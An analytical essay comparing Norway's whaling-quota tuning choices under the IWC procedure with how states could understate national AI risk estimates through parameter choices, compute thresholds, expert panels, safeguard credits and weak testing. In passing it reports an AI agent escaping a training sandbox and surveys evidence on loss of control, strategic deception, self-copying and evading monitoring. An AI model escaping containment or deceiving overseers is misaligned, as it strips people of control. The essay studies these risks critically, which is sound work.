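In 1982 the Commission voted to halt commercial whaling from 1986 and asked its Scientific Committee for a safer way to set quotas. The committee developed the Revised Management Procedure (RMP). Øien, Biuw and colleagues list its three objectives in *Previous, current and future monitoring and management of common minke whales* (2024): stable catch limits, a low risk of depleting a stock, and the highest catch that can continue indefinitely. The last two conflict, because a larger catch leaves fewer whales.

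The procedure needs only the catch history and a series of whale population estimates with their margins of error. The estimates are based on counts by observers on ships that sail along set lines. Even directly on the ship's track, observers spot only 25 to 75 per cent of minke whales, depending on conditions. Norway therefore puts two independent teams on each ship and uses the whales that only one team saw to estimate how many both missed.

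At the core of the procedure is the Catch Limit Algorithm. It tries many combinations of three unknowns: how fast the stock can grow, how far whaling has reduced it, and how far the surveys overcount or undercount. Combinations that fit the catches and surveys better get more weight. The algorithm then works out a catch limit for each combination. If the stock is below 54 per cent of its carrying capacity, which is the number of whales the sea could support without whaling, the limit is zero. Above that level, the formula is:

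catch limit = 3 × growth parameter × (stock as a share of carrying capacity − 0.54) × number of whales

With a growth parameter of 1 per cent, the limit for 100,000 whales is 480 if the population is at 70 per cent of carrying capacity and 180 if it is at 60 per cent.

The algorithm ranks all these limits from lowest to highest and takes the one at a fixed position in the ranking. Poor surveys leave many combinations in which the stock is badly depleted, and these lower the limit. A new survey can therefore raise the limit by reducing uncertainty, even if it finds no more whales. Old data also lead to a deduction. In its 2026 advice, *Fin whale Balaenoptera physalus*, Iceland's Marine and Freshwater Research Institute cut the catch by 20 per cent because the estimates from the 2024 survey were still awaiting approval.

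### The tuning level

The position in the ranking determines how cautious the procedure is, and scientists choose it by simulation. They simulate 100 years of whale stocks managed by the algorithm and adjust the position until the median stock ends at a chosen share of carrying capacity, called the tuning level. Aldrin, Huseby and Schweder (2006) explain that the original simulations assumed slow-breeding whales, whose largest sustainable catch was 1 per cent of the mature animals a year.

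The Scientific Committee tested tuning levels of 0.60, 0.66 and 0.72 and found all three acceptable. The values came from the IWC's previous rules, which assumed that a stock gives its largest sustainable catch at 60 per cent of its size before whaling. The Commission instructed the committee to use 0.72. The catch limit falls roughly in a straight line as the tuning level rises from 0.60 to 0.72.

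A tuning level of 0.60 does not mean that the real stock will settle at 60 per cent. If the real whales breed faster than the simulated ones, more than 60 per cent will be left. The simulated stocks also approach their final size very slowly, so *A note on tuning the Catch Limit Algorithm for commercial baleen whaling* (Aldrin, Huseby and Schweder, 2008) proposed simulating 300 years instead of 100.

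The International Whaling Commission accepted the finished procedure in its *Resolution on the Revised Management Scheme* (1994), adding that the specification "should not be modified, reconfigured or adjusted" without its express instruction. It also resolved that nobody should implement the procedure until a wider scheme, including international inspection, was part of the convention's binding rules. The members never agreed on that scheme, so Norway's use of the procedure departs from the resolution whatever tuning level it chooses.

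### Norway's quotas since 1993

Norway halted commercial whaling after the 1987 season and resumed it in 1993, hunting only minke whales. Its government decided to base quotas on the RMP. The first quotas used tuning levels close to 0.72 and later ones used 0.60, according to *Råd for Nordatlantisk vågehval 2026*, the quota advice from Norway's Institute of Marine Research (Biuw and Øien, 2026). The advice does not date the change.

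On 19 April 2004, the fisheries minister told parliament in a letter that Norway used the whole range of levels that the Scientific Committee had tested, and that quotas would be only half as large at the Commission's level. Norway had therefore moved well below 0.72 by then. The letter is printed in Stortinget's *Innstilling frå næringskomiteen om norsk sjøpattedyrpolitikk*, a report by parliament's industry committee.

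The table condenses the quotas and catches that Biuw and Øien list. The total quota includes unused quota carried over from earlier years. A dash means that these documents do not give a date for the level.

| Years | Tuning level | Base quota per year | Total quota per year | Catch per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1993–1994 | Close to 0.72 | 296 | 296–319 | 226–280 |
| 1995 | – | 232 | 232 | 218 |
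| 1996–2000 | – | 232 | 425–753 | 388–625 |
| 2001–2005 | Below 0.72 by 2004 | 549 | 549–796 | 544–647 |
| 2006–2008 | – | 1,052 | 1,052 | 536–597 |
| 2009–2015 | – | 885 | 885–1,286 | 464–736 |
| 2016–2021 | – | 880 | 880–1,278 | 429–591 |
| 2022–2025 | 0.60 | 917 | 917–1,406 | 415–581 |

The base quota of 232 for 1996–2000 looks wrong. Whalers caught 2,812 whales from 1995 to 2000, about twice what six years at 232 would allow, and a hunt that exceeds its base quota leaves nothing to carry over. The government must have used a higher figure for those years. The apparent doubling of the base quota in 2001 is therefore weak evidence that the change happened that year. *Tuning of the catch limit algorithm*, a report by two statisticians at the Norwegian Computing Center (Huseby and Aldrin, 2000), would fit that date because it was written in November 2000, but the total quota fell in 2001,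 from 655 to 549.

### The effect of the parameter and the effect of surveys

The Icelandic fin whale advice shows the effect of the parameter alone, because it compares two tuning levels using the same surveys and catches. The limit is 150 whales at a tuning level of 0.60 and 91 at 0.72, a cut of 39 per cent. The Norwegian minister's "half" was a somewhat larger effect, for a different species and stock.

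New surveys seem to have had less effect, at least recently. Havforskningsinstituttet (the Institute of Marine Research) reported in 2021 that the count for 2014–2019 was about 50 per cent higher overall than in earlier periods. The rise was only 15 to 20 per cent in the eastern area, where Norwegians do almost all their whaling, according to Sjøpattedyrutvalget (2022), the official advisory committee on marine mammals. The base quota rose by 4 per cent, from 880 to 917. The algorithm uses the whole series of surveys, so a single high count should not change the quota much.

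The near doubling of the base quota in 2006 is harder to explain. The latest stock estimate was 107,205 whales, down from an earlier 118,000, but the surveys may have made the estimate more certain. The other obvious explanation is that the government lowered the tuning level. In May 2004 all the parties on the industry committee except the Socialist Left had asked the government to increase the catch substantially. But the timing alone does not prove that the government changed the parameter in 2006.

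Norway's 0.60 may also be more lenient than the original 0.60. Øien and colleagues write that the Norwegian target assumes a sustainable catch of 1 per cent of all whales at least a year old, whereas the original simulations used 1 per cent of mature whales. The Norwegian assumption makes the simulated whales more productive, so a larger catch would still leave 60 per cent of them.

The parameter matters even though Norwegian whalers now catch far less than they are allowed. The base quota for the eastern area is 664 whales. If the Commission's stricter value cut it by 39 to 50 per cent, as the Icelandic and Norwegian comparisons suggest, it would be about 330 to 400. Norway caught between 415 and 581 whales there each year from 2022 to 2025. This is a rough estimate, but it suggests that recent catches would have exceeded the reduced base quota.

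### Norway's case and its critics' case

Critics argue that Norway kept the method's name but made it less cautious. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *End Commercial Whaling* (2024), published with four other campaign groups, stresses that the IWC approved the procedure "with a specific tuning level". On this view, a quota calculated at 0.60 is not an RMP quota. Official descriptions can obscure the difference. In 2016 Sjøpattedyrutvalget wrote that Norway sets quotas under a procedure drawn up by the IWC's Scientific Committee, which is true but omits that the Commission had chosen a different tuning level.

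Norway's first defence is legal. Under the convention, a member that objects to a decision is not bound by it. Norway objected to the moratorium and to a 1985 decision that classed the north-east Atlantic minke stock as protected. It therefore sets its own quotas, and it could have used a different method or none. The 1994 resolution was also not part of the binding rules.

Norway can also point out that the Scientific Committee found 0.60 acceptable, and tested it again for North Atlantic minke whales in 2017. The North Atlantic Marine Mammal Commission's scientists adopted the same level for their advice to Iceland. All of that commission's members (Norway, Iceland, Greenland and the Faroe Islands) hunt whales, so its support is less independent than the IWC committee's.

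The last part of the defence is the state of the stock. The estimate for the eastern area was about 80,000 whales in 1996–2001 and 105,000 in 2014–2019, and Biuw and Øien regard the stock as stable throughout. The International Union for Conservation of Nature lists the species as least concern. This is good evidence that the actual hunt has done no serious harm, but much weaker evidence that the quotas are safe, because whalers have not caught a full base quota in any year since 2006.

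Norway has also been open about its choice. The minister explained it to parliament, and the institute's yearly advice gives both values. The inputs are also well checked. In 2003 state inspectors were on board throughout the hunt, and a register holds DNA profiles of nearly every minke whale caught since 1997. The Commission noted in 1994 that the Soviet Union, by contrast, had significantly under-reported its catches. Norway's conduct is not falsification, and it hardly counts as permitted exploitation, since Norway openly rejected the Commission's value instead of looking for a gap in the rules.

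### Scientific parameters and tolerance parameters

The same Norwegian documents contain a dispute about another parameter, the growth rate of whale stocks. The minister argued that the procedure's limit of 1 per cent a year was certainly too low, that 2 per cent would be quite safe and that many people would argue for 4. The growth rate is mainly a scientific parameter because it describes the world, and better data on births and deaths could show that a value is wrong.

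The tuning level is a tolerance parameter, meaning one that expresses how much risk or damage someone will accept. If researchers knew exactly how many minke whales there are and how fast they breed, they could agree on what each tuning level would do to the stock, but a whaler and a conservationist could still disagree about whether to leave 60 or 72 per cent of it. The Commission's 0.72 is no more scientific than Norway's 0.60, and the case for using 0.72 is that the members chose it together.

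Science can still narrow the choice. The Scientific Committee's simulations showed which levels kept the risk of depletion low, and Norway stayed inside the tested range despite considerable pressure to leave it. The majority on the industry committee thought the stock could bear a catch of 1,800 a year until the next survey estimate, but the base quota never went above 1,052. The Socialist Left members also wanted more whaling, but only under a strategy that scientists had thoroughly tested, so they asked for research into whether the tested range could be widened.

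Some parameters depend partly on science and partly on how much risk is acceptable. The minister wrote that the limit on growth should itself balance precaution against the evidence, so a cautious reviewer could defend 1 per cent while believing that the true rate is higher. Choosing how pessimistic a value to use for an AI model's safeguards also involves both kinds of judgement.

Reviewers who check only whether the science is correct cannot decide between two tolerances. The IWC's scientists can check Norway's surveys and confirm that the calculation is right, but they would reach the same verdict at 0.60 and at 0.72. In the Fisheries Agency of Japan's *Report of a Panel Appointed to Review Research and Recommendations* (2024), reviewers found that catch limits of 56 sei whales and 154 Bryde's whales were in line with the RMP "and hence acceptable on that basis". Such a finding shows that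 a government's scientists followed the procedure, but not how much risk the government should accept. If states want comparable results, they have to agree on the tolerance themselves, or at least publish the result at a common tolerance beside the result at their own, as the Icelandic advice does.

### Current practice

Norway's base quota for 2022–2027 is 917 whales a year, with 664 in the eastern area and 253 around the island of Jan Mayen, where nobody has caught a whale since 2010. The institute calculated the quota in 2021, before the IWC's scientists had examined the new survey, whose estimate they approved in 2022.

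Norway's own advisers now disagree mainly about unused quotas. The RMP lets whalers carry over unused quota within the same six-year period and the same small area. The small areas are meant to keep the hunt from falling too heavily on one local stock. Norway instead pools the unused quotas from the four eastern small areas and carries over the total. By 2026 that total had reached 724 whales, more than a full year's base quota.

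The institute put three options to the advisory committee in November 2025. Without carry-over, the 2026 quota would be 917 whales. Carrying over only the previous year's unused quota would give 1,152, and the existing practice would give 1,641. The institute recommended 1,641, although Biuw and Øien write that it is uncertain whether pooling on this scale is compatible with sustainable management under the RMP. The campaign group ORCA objected in *Norway raises its 2026 whaling quota* that whalers had caught only 429 whales in 2025, far below that year's quota.

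The IWC's scientists have never tested this form of carry-over. The institute wants them to run new simulations and wants Norway to consider changing the practice before the next base quota takes effect in 2028. Simulations can help to show how pooling affects local stocks, but not whether to choose 0.60 or 0.72.

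## A national AI risk estimate worked through with numbers

The dispute over Norway's quotas concerned one parameter. An AI risk estimate would be the product of several, so a state could get a much lower result from a few modest choices, each of which it could defend.

### A published model of AI-enabled harm

SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk management, has made one of the more detailed attempts to quantify harm from AI. Its *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models cyberattacks in which people use AI.

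The modellers choose a set of attack scenarios and estimate the baseline risk of each one without AI. To do this, they break each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' tactics and techniques, and gather data on the steps that matter.

When the modellers add AI, they use scores on two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench, as indicators of what a model can do. A score is not a probability, so experts have to estimate how much a model with that score would change each part of the risk. They use a Delphi process, in which they give estimates separately, see the group's estimates and then revise their own. The modellers also use language models as stand-ins for experts to produce values automatically.

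Finally, they link the parts in a Bayesian network, a set of variables in which the probability of each depends on the ones that feed into it. They draw random samples from the network to get a spread of possible results instead of a single figure. From this they calculate how much AI raises the expected harm relative to the baseline.

A state that publishes only one number hides the spread around it, which can be wide even when the experts are fairly confident. Suppose they think each of three factors could be anywhere from a third of the middle value to three times it. The product could plausibly be too high or too low by a factor of about seven if their errors are independent, and by a factor of 27 if all the errors go the same way.

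Cyberattacks are also an easy case, because they happen constantly and leave records. Nobody has a comparable record of AI-assisted pandemics, so a national assessor would depend much more on expert opinion. Using language models as experts has its own problem: an assessor can cheaply rerun them with different prompts until the answer suits. (If the assessor has to publish the prompts and name the model, a reviewer can rerun them too, which is harder to do with a panel of professors.)

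### An invented estimate

The following example is invented and much simpler than SaferAI's model. A state has to estimate how many catastrophic events a year its AI systems will cause, and the agreed limit is 0.001, or one event in a thousand years. The method is:

expected events a year = share of systems counted × attempts a year × chance of success × (1 − safeguard credit)

With central values, the result is 1.0 × 10 × 0.002 × 0.5 = 0.01, ten times the limit. The table shows how the result changes as the assessor replaces each central value with a more favourable one.

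| Factor | Central value | Favourable value | Estimate falls by a factor of | Estimate after this change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of systems counted | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 0.006 |
| Attempts a year | 10 | 5 | 2 | 0.003 |
| Chance of success | 0.002 | 0.001 | 2 | 0.0015 |
| Safeguard credit | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 0.0006 |

The state passes with a final estimate about 17 times lower than the central one, although no single change lowered it by more than a factor of 2.5.

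Even if each favourable value is plausible on its own, the combination may be very unlikely. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the true number of attempts is as low as 5, and that the state's figures for success and safeguards each have the same chance of being right or too pessimistic. If the three errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the true product of the three values is as low as the state's is only between 1 and 2 per cent. A reviewer who checked only whether each value was plausible would approve all three.

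The limit is a tolerance parameter, like the whale tuning level, and the example assumes that states have already agreed on it. Companies have mostly avoided setting one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve AI developers against 65 criteria, and every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" without any measurable condition. If the limit for states were that vague, a state could claim to meet it without adjusting its estimate.

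### Military and unreleased systems

An assessor who counts only 60 per cent of systems would probably leave out military systems and those that companies have not released, and could give respectable reasons for both. Armed forces have their own safety rules and cannot publish what their systems do, and the EU's AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. For unreleased systems, the assessor could argue that the public has no access to them and so cannot misuse them.

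An estimate limited to released models would miss the danger from unreleased ones, which could be stolen or can escape their operators' control. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped a training sandbox, an enclosed test environment (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

Unreleased models can also be the most capable. In December 2026 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published a chart that included three internal models from August, September and November. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reported that the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's best released model. Disclosures like this are the most direct evidence against a state that counts only released models. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, already requires large developers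 to publish a safety framework that covers internal use.

The formula also treats every system as equally dangerous, which makes the omission look smaller than it is. If a state omits four of its ten systems, it counts 60 per cent of them, but if those four carry 80 per cent of the risk, it counts only 20 per cent of the risk. A better method would weight systems by capability. The state could report one combined figure for its military systems without describing any of them, though outsiders could check it against little more than budgets, chip purchases and electricity use.

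### Training-compute thresholds

Lawmakers have usually decided which models to cover by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. SB 53 uses 10²⁶. Such a threshold is appealing because a developer knows roughly how much compute a model will take before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model.

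Assessors commonly count training operations in one of two ways. The first multiplies the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data, and then by six. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU threshold of 10²⁵. The second starts from the hardware. If 10,000 chips can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second and run at 40 per cent of that speed for 30 days, they perform slightly more than 10²⁵ operations. If the assessor assumes 35 per cent instead, the total is 9.1 × 10²⁴, so the model falls below the threshold and is left out of the estimate.

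Both laws count compute beyond the initial training. The EU's includes synthetic data generation and fine-tuning before release, and California's includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Compute is harder to count when a small model acquires much of a large model's ability by training on its answers, because the assessor must decide how much of the large model's compute to include. A model can also perform better if it has longer to reason about each question, which adds nothing to its training total.

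The largest source of undercounting requires no evasion, because better training methods let developers build a more capable model with the same compute or less. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 had used less than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. If four of ten systems in the invented state fell between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, a threshold of 10²⁶ would by itself reduce the share counted to 0.6.

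According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, also said that a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs alone could miss capable models. He said it had already left an incident involving Hugging Face outside the rules. Anthropic called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to cover more of Anthropic's models than of most rivals', because the company believes it trains more efficiently. That makes the recommendation more credible, though it also lets Anthropic advertise its efficiency.

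McCandlish also said that outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's compute. Laboratories keep these figures secret for competitive reasons, so a reviewer working from public information could easily misjudge whether a model is above a threshold.

Some readers thought the disclosure weakened the case for international agreements based on monitoring chips. The LessWrong user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, noted that the figures include both initial training and reinforcement learning, and worried that unmonitored computers might soon be enough to build dangerous models. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's statement covers most of the year's models, so the strongest ones could have used more compute. If Nesov is right, a threshold of 10²⁶ would still cover the strongest models but would miss capable ones just below them.

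### Perplexity as a yardstick

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for comparing developers' progress by perplexity, which is closer to a measure of ability than compute is. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. A model that gives the correct next token a geometric average probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. Researchers often report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

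Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits and not cross them until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, endorsed the measure eight days later. As Constantin pointed out, they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The proposal concerns the pace of development, but states could use the same number to decide which models a national estimate must include.

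Perplexity has an advantage over compute because it improves when a developer finds a more efficient way to train. An employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, made this point in a personal capacity under the name Tenobrus. A colleague, Ajeya Cotra, called perplexity a natural metric for limits. Both comments appear in a review by the blogger thezvi (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Thezvi was also supportive but saw two obvious problems: the measure covers only the first stage of training, and different developers' scores are hard to compare.

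Kaplan, who called loss an excellent research tool, made similar objections with data. Perplexity measures a model before reinforcement learning, which can greatly increase what the model can do. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its reasoning model o3, yet scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5, the weaker model, first. The companies measure loss on different data and Anthropic tested the models under different settings, so small differences mean little, but the 12-point gap between GPT-4.5 and o3 is hard to dismiss.

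Kaplan's most relevant objection here is that a developer could game a limit on loss by changing its training so that the loss looks worse while the model is no less capable. Kaplan thinks this would cost almost nothing, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), whereas car manufacturers had to fit tyres and adjust brakes. Kaplan also expects a limit on loss to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more likely to make models behave in ways people didn't intend. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for this stage and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

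The way a developer divides text into tokens also changes the score. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,200. If one developer's software divides the passage into 1,500 tokens and the other's into 2,000, the losses per token are 0.8 and 0.6, and only the second model has crossed a limit of 0.7. Davidmanheim (2026) observed in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which makes this a practical problem. Dividing the loss by characters instead of tokens would fix most of it, but would not stop a developer from making the loss worse on purpose.

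A limit on perplexity would miss some progress, but how much is uncertain. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Vladimir Ivanov compared reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52 per cent as fast as it did at the frontier of such models, with a range of 35 to 75 per cent. If the leading companies' models behave in the same way, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, capping perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Progress might slow less under an actual cap, since companies would then put all their effort into improving models in other ways.

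Pachocki partly anticipates these objections by basing the proposed limits on perplexity "and other measurements". Kaplan would add measures of finished models' overall ability, their ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research, and would involve independent evaluators with access to the laboratories' internal processes. A shared method seems better if it combines measures than if it relies on one. If a rule counted any model above a compute threshold, below a loss threshold or above a capability score, a developer would have to game all three measures to keep a model out. The rule would also cover some harmless models, whose developers would have to pay for assessments that found nothing.

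### Attempts and missing threat models

An assessor could lower the estimate from ten attempts a year to five, and appear rigorous, by counting only attempts that the police or intelligence services have recorded. Those records mostly describe a time when an attack required more skill, and more people may try if AI makes an attack easier. Developers' reports of accounts they have banned for misuse would help to show whether the lower figure is still right.

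The assessor could also leave out a whole threat model, an account of how some kind of harm would come about. Suppose five of the ten expected attempts come from people and the other five from AI systems trying to escape human control. If the assessor decides that the evidence for loss of control is too weak to include, the expected number of attempts falls from ten to five.

An official could find support for this in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, in which Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) examined 19 studies of eight properties that might contribute to loss of control, such as strategic deception. They judged that the evidence overall made loss of control "weakly plausible". The two available studies of a model's ability to copy itself without help pointed in opposite directions.

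But Uuk and colleagues use "weakly plausible" to describe the quality of the evidence, and say that it is not a probability. The evidence is weak mostly because the test conditions were artificial, not because the tests found nothing. Researchers may never be able to responsibly run realistic tests for the most dangerous properties. A rule that includes only well-demonstrated threats could therefore exclude loss of control until it happened. The studies also covered models only up to mid-2025, and OpenAI's sandbox escape came more than a year later.

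Uuk and colleagues also advise regulators not to divert resources from risks with stronger evidence, so an assessor might honestly give loss of control a low number. Zero is much harder to defend, especially in the EU, whose code of practice for general-purpose AI names loss of control as one of four systemic risks that developers must assess. Threats that nobody has thought of are another gap, and Stelling and colleagues found that most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for them.

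### The choice of experts

The chance that an attempt succeeds would come largely from expert judgement, informed by test scores. Suppose five experts give 0.0005, 0.001, 0.002, 0.003 and 0.02. The median is 0.002, the central value in the example. If the ministry replaces the two most worried experts with two who say 0.0005 and 0.001, the median falls to 0.001, even though every expert has answered honestly.

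The estimate also depends on how the assessor combines the answers. The mean of the original five is 0.0053, more than twice the median, because one expert's estimate is far higher than the rest. No agreed rule settles whether that expert is an outlier or the only one who has understood the problem. If the method did not specify the mean or the median, the state could choose between them after seeing the answers.

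A state could justify its panel by saying that it wanted people with practical experience, such as virologists, rather than people who work on AI risk. That could be a sound reason, because virologists know how often laboratory work fails, which outsiders tend to underestimate. But they may know less about how much a model can help a beginner. A second panel chosen by someone else would show how far the result depends on who is on the panel, and so would a trial in which beginners attempted a harmless version of the task with and without the model. Changing the panel would not correct for weak test settings, which can lower the scores that the experts see.

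Publishing the experts' names would help readers look for bias. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), the companion to SaferAI's cyber study, names 20 expert advisers and reviewers. If a government objects that experts speak more freely in private, it could publish their fields, employers and individual estimates without linking the estimates to names.

### Untested safeguards

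The safeguard credit has the largest effect in the example. An assessor could take the 80 per cent figure from a developer's own test, in which filters stopped 80 per cent of harmful requests. Even if the test is sound, the credit may be wrong, because the formula uses the share of attempts that fail, and an attacker can send more than one request in an attempt. If each request has an independent 80 per cent chance of being stopped, an attacker who sends ten has only an 11 per cent chance of failing every time. Real requests are not independent, since a good filter may block every version of a question, and a company can ban the account, but the true credit could still be well below 80 per cent.

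Safeguards also work only where someone has installed them. Suppose 30 per cent of attackers use a stolen copy of the model, or a model that anyone may download and modify. If the filters stop 80 per cent of the other attackers but none of this group, the state can claim credit for stopping 0.7 × 0.8, or 56 per cent, of all attackers. This correction alone raises its estimate from 0.0006 to about 0.0013, which is above the limit.

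Some safeguards have never been tested. Stelling and colleagues found that companies tend to promise to develop protective measures instead of specifying them in advance, and that their plans for loss of control mostly describe open research questions. An assessor who gives credit for such a plan is crediting a safeguard that does not exist yet. Even a measure that worked at release may fail when attackers find new methods, so Stelling and colleagues want developers to keep verifying it throughout a model's life. An assessor should probably reduce the credit based on last year's test until someone repeats it.

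### Defaults, ranges and sensitivity

The method itself can make these moves harder, for example by fixing a parameter at the same value for every state. If the rules set the safeguard credit at 0.5, the state in the example gets 0.0015 and fails, whatever its official argues. Fixed values also make results easier to compare, but they give the same credit to states with very different safeguards. A state whose safeguards stop 90 per cent of attempts would appear five times as dangerous as it is, and improving them would not lower its estimate.

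A cautious default is more flexible. Every state starts from a pessimistic value, such as a credit of 0.3, and can use a better one if it supplies evidence that meets a required standard, such as a month of attacks by independent testers. This makes the state pay for the evidence and gives it a reason to collect it. The whaling procedure is similar, since poor surveys lower the catch limit. The EU also presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations pose systemic risk, but a developer can try to show that its model does not.

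Cautious defaults still overstate the risk of a careful state that cannot afford the tests, and this would fall hardest on small countries. Pessimistic errors multiply just as favourable ones do, so three values that are each twice too high make the result eight times too high. A government facing costly duties because of such a figure could fairly complain. Governments would also negotiate the defaults, and a state that the others badly need to join could win favourable ones, as Russia and Japan did with their forest caps in 2001.

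Mandatory ranges leave the assessor some judgement. Suppose the rules require states to count every system and allow 8 to 15 attempts, a chance of success of 0.001 to 0.005 and a credit of 0.2 to 0.6. The lowest possible estimate is then 0.0032 and the highest is 0.06. A state can still choose the favourable end of every range, but its estimate will be only about 3 times lower than the central result, instead of 17 times lower, and it fails. Ranges also go out of date. If models improve quickly, a ceiling of 0.005 on the chance of success could become too low within a year, and the rules would then oblige honest states to understate their risk. Setting a limit only on the favourable side would be safer.

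States could also publish how sensitive the result is to each choice. If the state in the example restores one central value at a time, its estimate rises from 0.0006 to 0.001 for scope, to 0.0012 for either attempts or the chance of success, and to 0.0015 for the safeguard credit. Readers would see that the state passes only if they accept all its choices, since even restoring scope, which has the smallest effect, brings the estimate exactly to the limit. A table of these results would take little work to produce once the model exists. Forsell and colleagues' twelve versions of Europe's forest forecasts served much the same purpose.

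Such a table can mislead if it changes only one value at a time, because no single change here moves the result by more than a factor of 2.5. The state should therefore also publish the result with every input at its central value and, if it uses sampling, the mean and spread. Some of this could help attackers by revealing how often safeguards fail. The rules must also state which published result counts against the limit, or the government will cite the lowest one.

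Sensitivity tables cover only what the assessor has put into the model. They would not reveal a secret military system, an omitted threat or a false test score. Reviewers would have to check a sample of the inputs themselves to find those.

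## How test settings change the measured danger of an AI model

In the invented estimate, experts judged an attacker's chance of success partly from test scores. A score depends on both the model and how the testers ran it. If a model fails to break into a practice computer network, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have stopped it too early, worded the task badly or withheld a tool it needed. Elicitation means ruling out such testing problems as the reason for the failure.

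A weak test is tempting because its result is reassuring. A model that solves 5 per cent of a set of hacking tasks seems fairly harmless, and a reader who sees only the score cannot tell that other settings would have given 30 per cent. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares testing a model on a tight computing budget to examining an expert under severe time pressure. A success usually proves that the model can do the task, but a failure proves only that it did not do it under those conditions, so careless testing tends to lower the estimate of danger. A state that wants a low estimate may therefore be able to get one with ordinary default settings, without an equivalent of Volkswagen's defeat device.

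### What the network's guidance leaves to the tester

The closest governments have come to common rules for these tests is *Best Practice*, which the members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed in July 2026. It is guidance for outside evaluators who run existing tests and use software, often another language model, to grade the answers.

The network warns that without effective elicitation, evaluators may seriously misjudge what a model can do. But it requires elicitation only to a level relevant to the purpose of the test, not to the model's highest ability, and the tester sets that purpose. A state could say it is studying typical use, give the model a plain prompt and little time, and stay within the guidance. The table lists the main choices the guidance leaves open.

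| Setting | What it controls | A choice that could lower the score |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling settings, such as temperature | How randomly the model picks each piece of text | A temperature that suits the model badly |
| Reasoning effort | How long the model thinks before it answers | Low effort, to save money |
| Serving configuration | Who runs the model, how much text it can take in and how coarsely the computer stores its numbers | A cheap host that runs a degraded version |
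| Safeguards | Whether the model refuses dangerous requests | Leaving them on and counting refusals as failures |
| Attempts | How many tries the model gets at each task | A single try |
| Scoring rule | How several tries combine into one result | Counting only tasks that the model solves most of the time |

A national estimate can understate a model's danger by counting its safeguards twice, an error that is easy to overlook. Suppose a model could complete 40 per cent of a set of dangerous tasks without safeguards, and its safeguards block half of those. Assessors who test it with the safeguards on would record 20 per cent. If they then multiplied that result by a safeguard credit of 0.5, they would report 10 per cent.

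The network relies mainly on documentation to guard against such choices. Evaluators should record which settings they tried, which they discarded and why, along with the model version, the company that served it and whether safeguards were on. They should keep full logs of what the model did and report the uncertainty in the results. The glossary also describes preregistration as best practice, meaning that testers agree on their experiments before they begin. An assessor who did all this would find it hard to run a test five ways and report only the lowest score. But the guidance is voluntary, and assessors can keep the records private without breaking any rule.

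One of the network's strongest warnings is about scores that are too high. Testers who adjust their prompts on the same questions they later report can fit the prompts to those questions, so the network suggests using 70 to 80 per cent of the questions for adjustment and saving the rest for the final test. For scores that are too low, it suggests comparing results with those the developer has published and investigating large differences. This would catch a broken set-up, but it would not help if the developer had also used weak test settings. A developer facing costly duties has much the same motive as the state to understate risk.

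The guidance also leaves out most of the evidence that an estimate of catastrophic risk would need. It does not cover tests of agents (models that plan, use tools and carry out long tasks by themselves), attempts to break through safeguards, human uplift studies (which measure how much a model helps people to do something), or the interpretation of results. An assessor could follow every recommendation and still not know whether a model would help a beginner make a pathogen. The members plan to turn to agents next, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a summary of their July meeting in Seoul by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

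A state can also cite cost as a respectable reason for a weak test. The network has not settled whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice. France's evaluation institute, INESIA, advises evaluators with few resources to start with light tests and go deeper if they see a signal. The advice is sensible, but a light test may miss the signal, and then nobody has a reason to look further.

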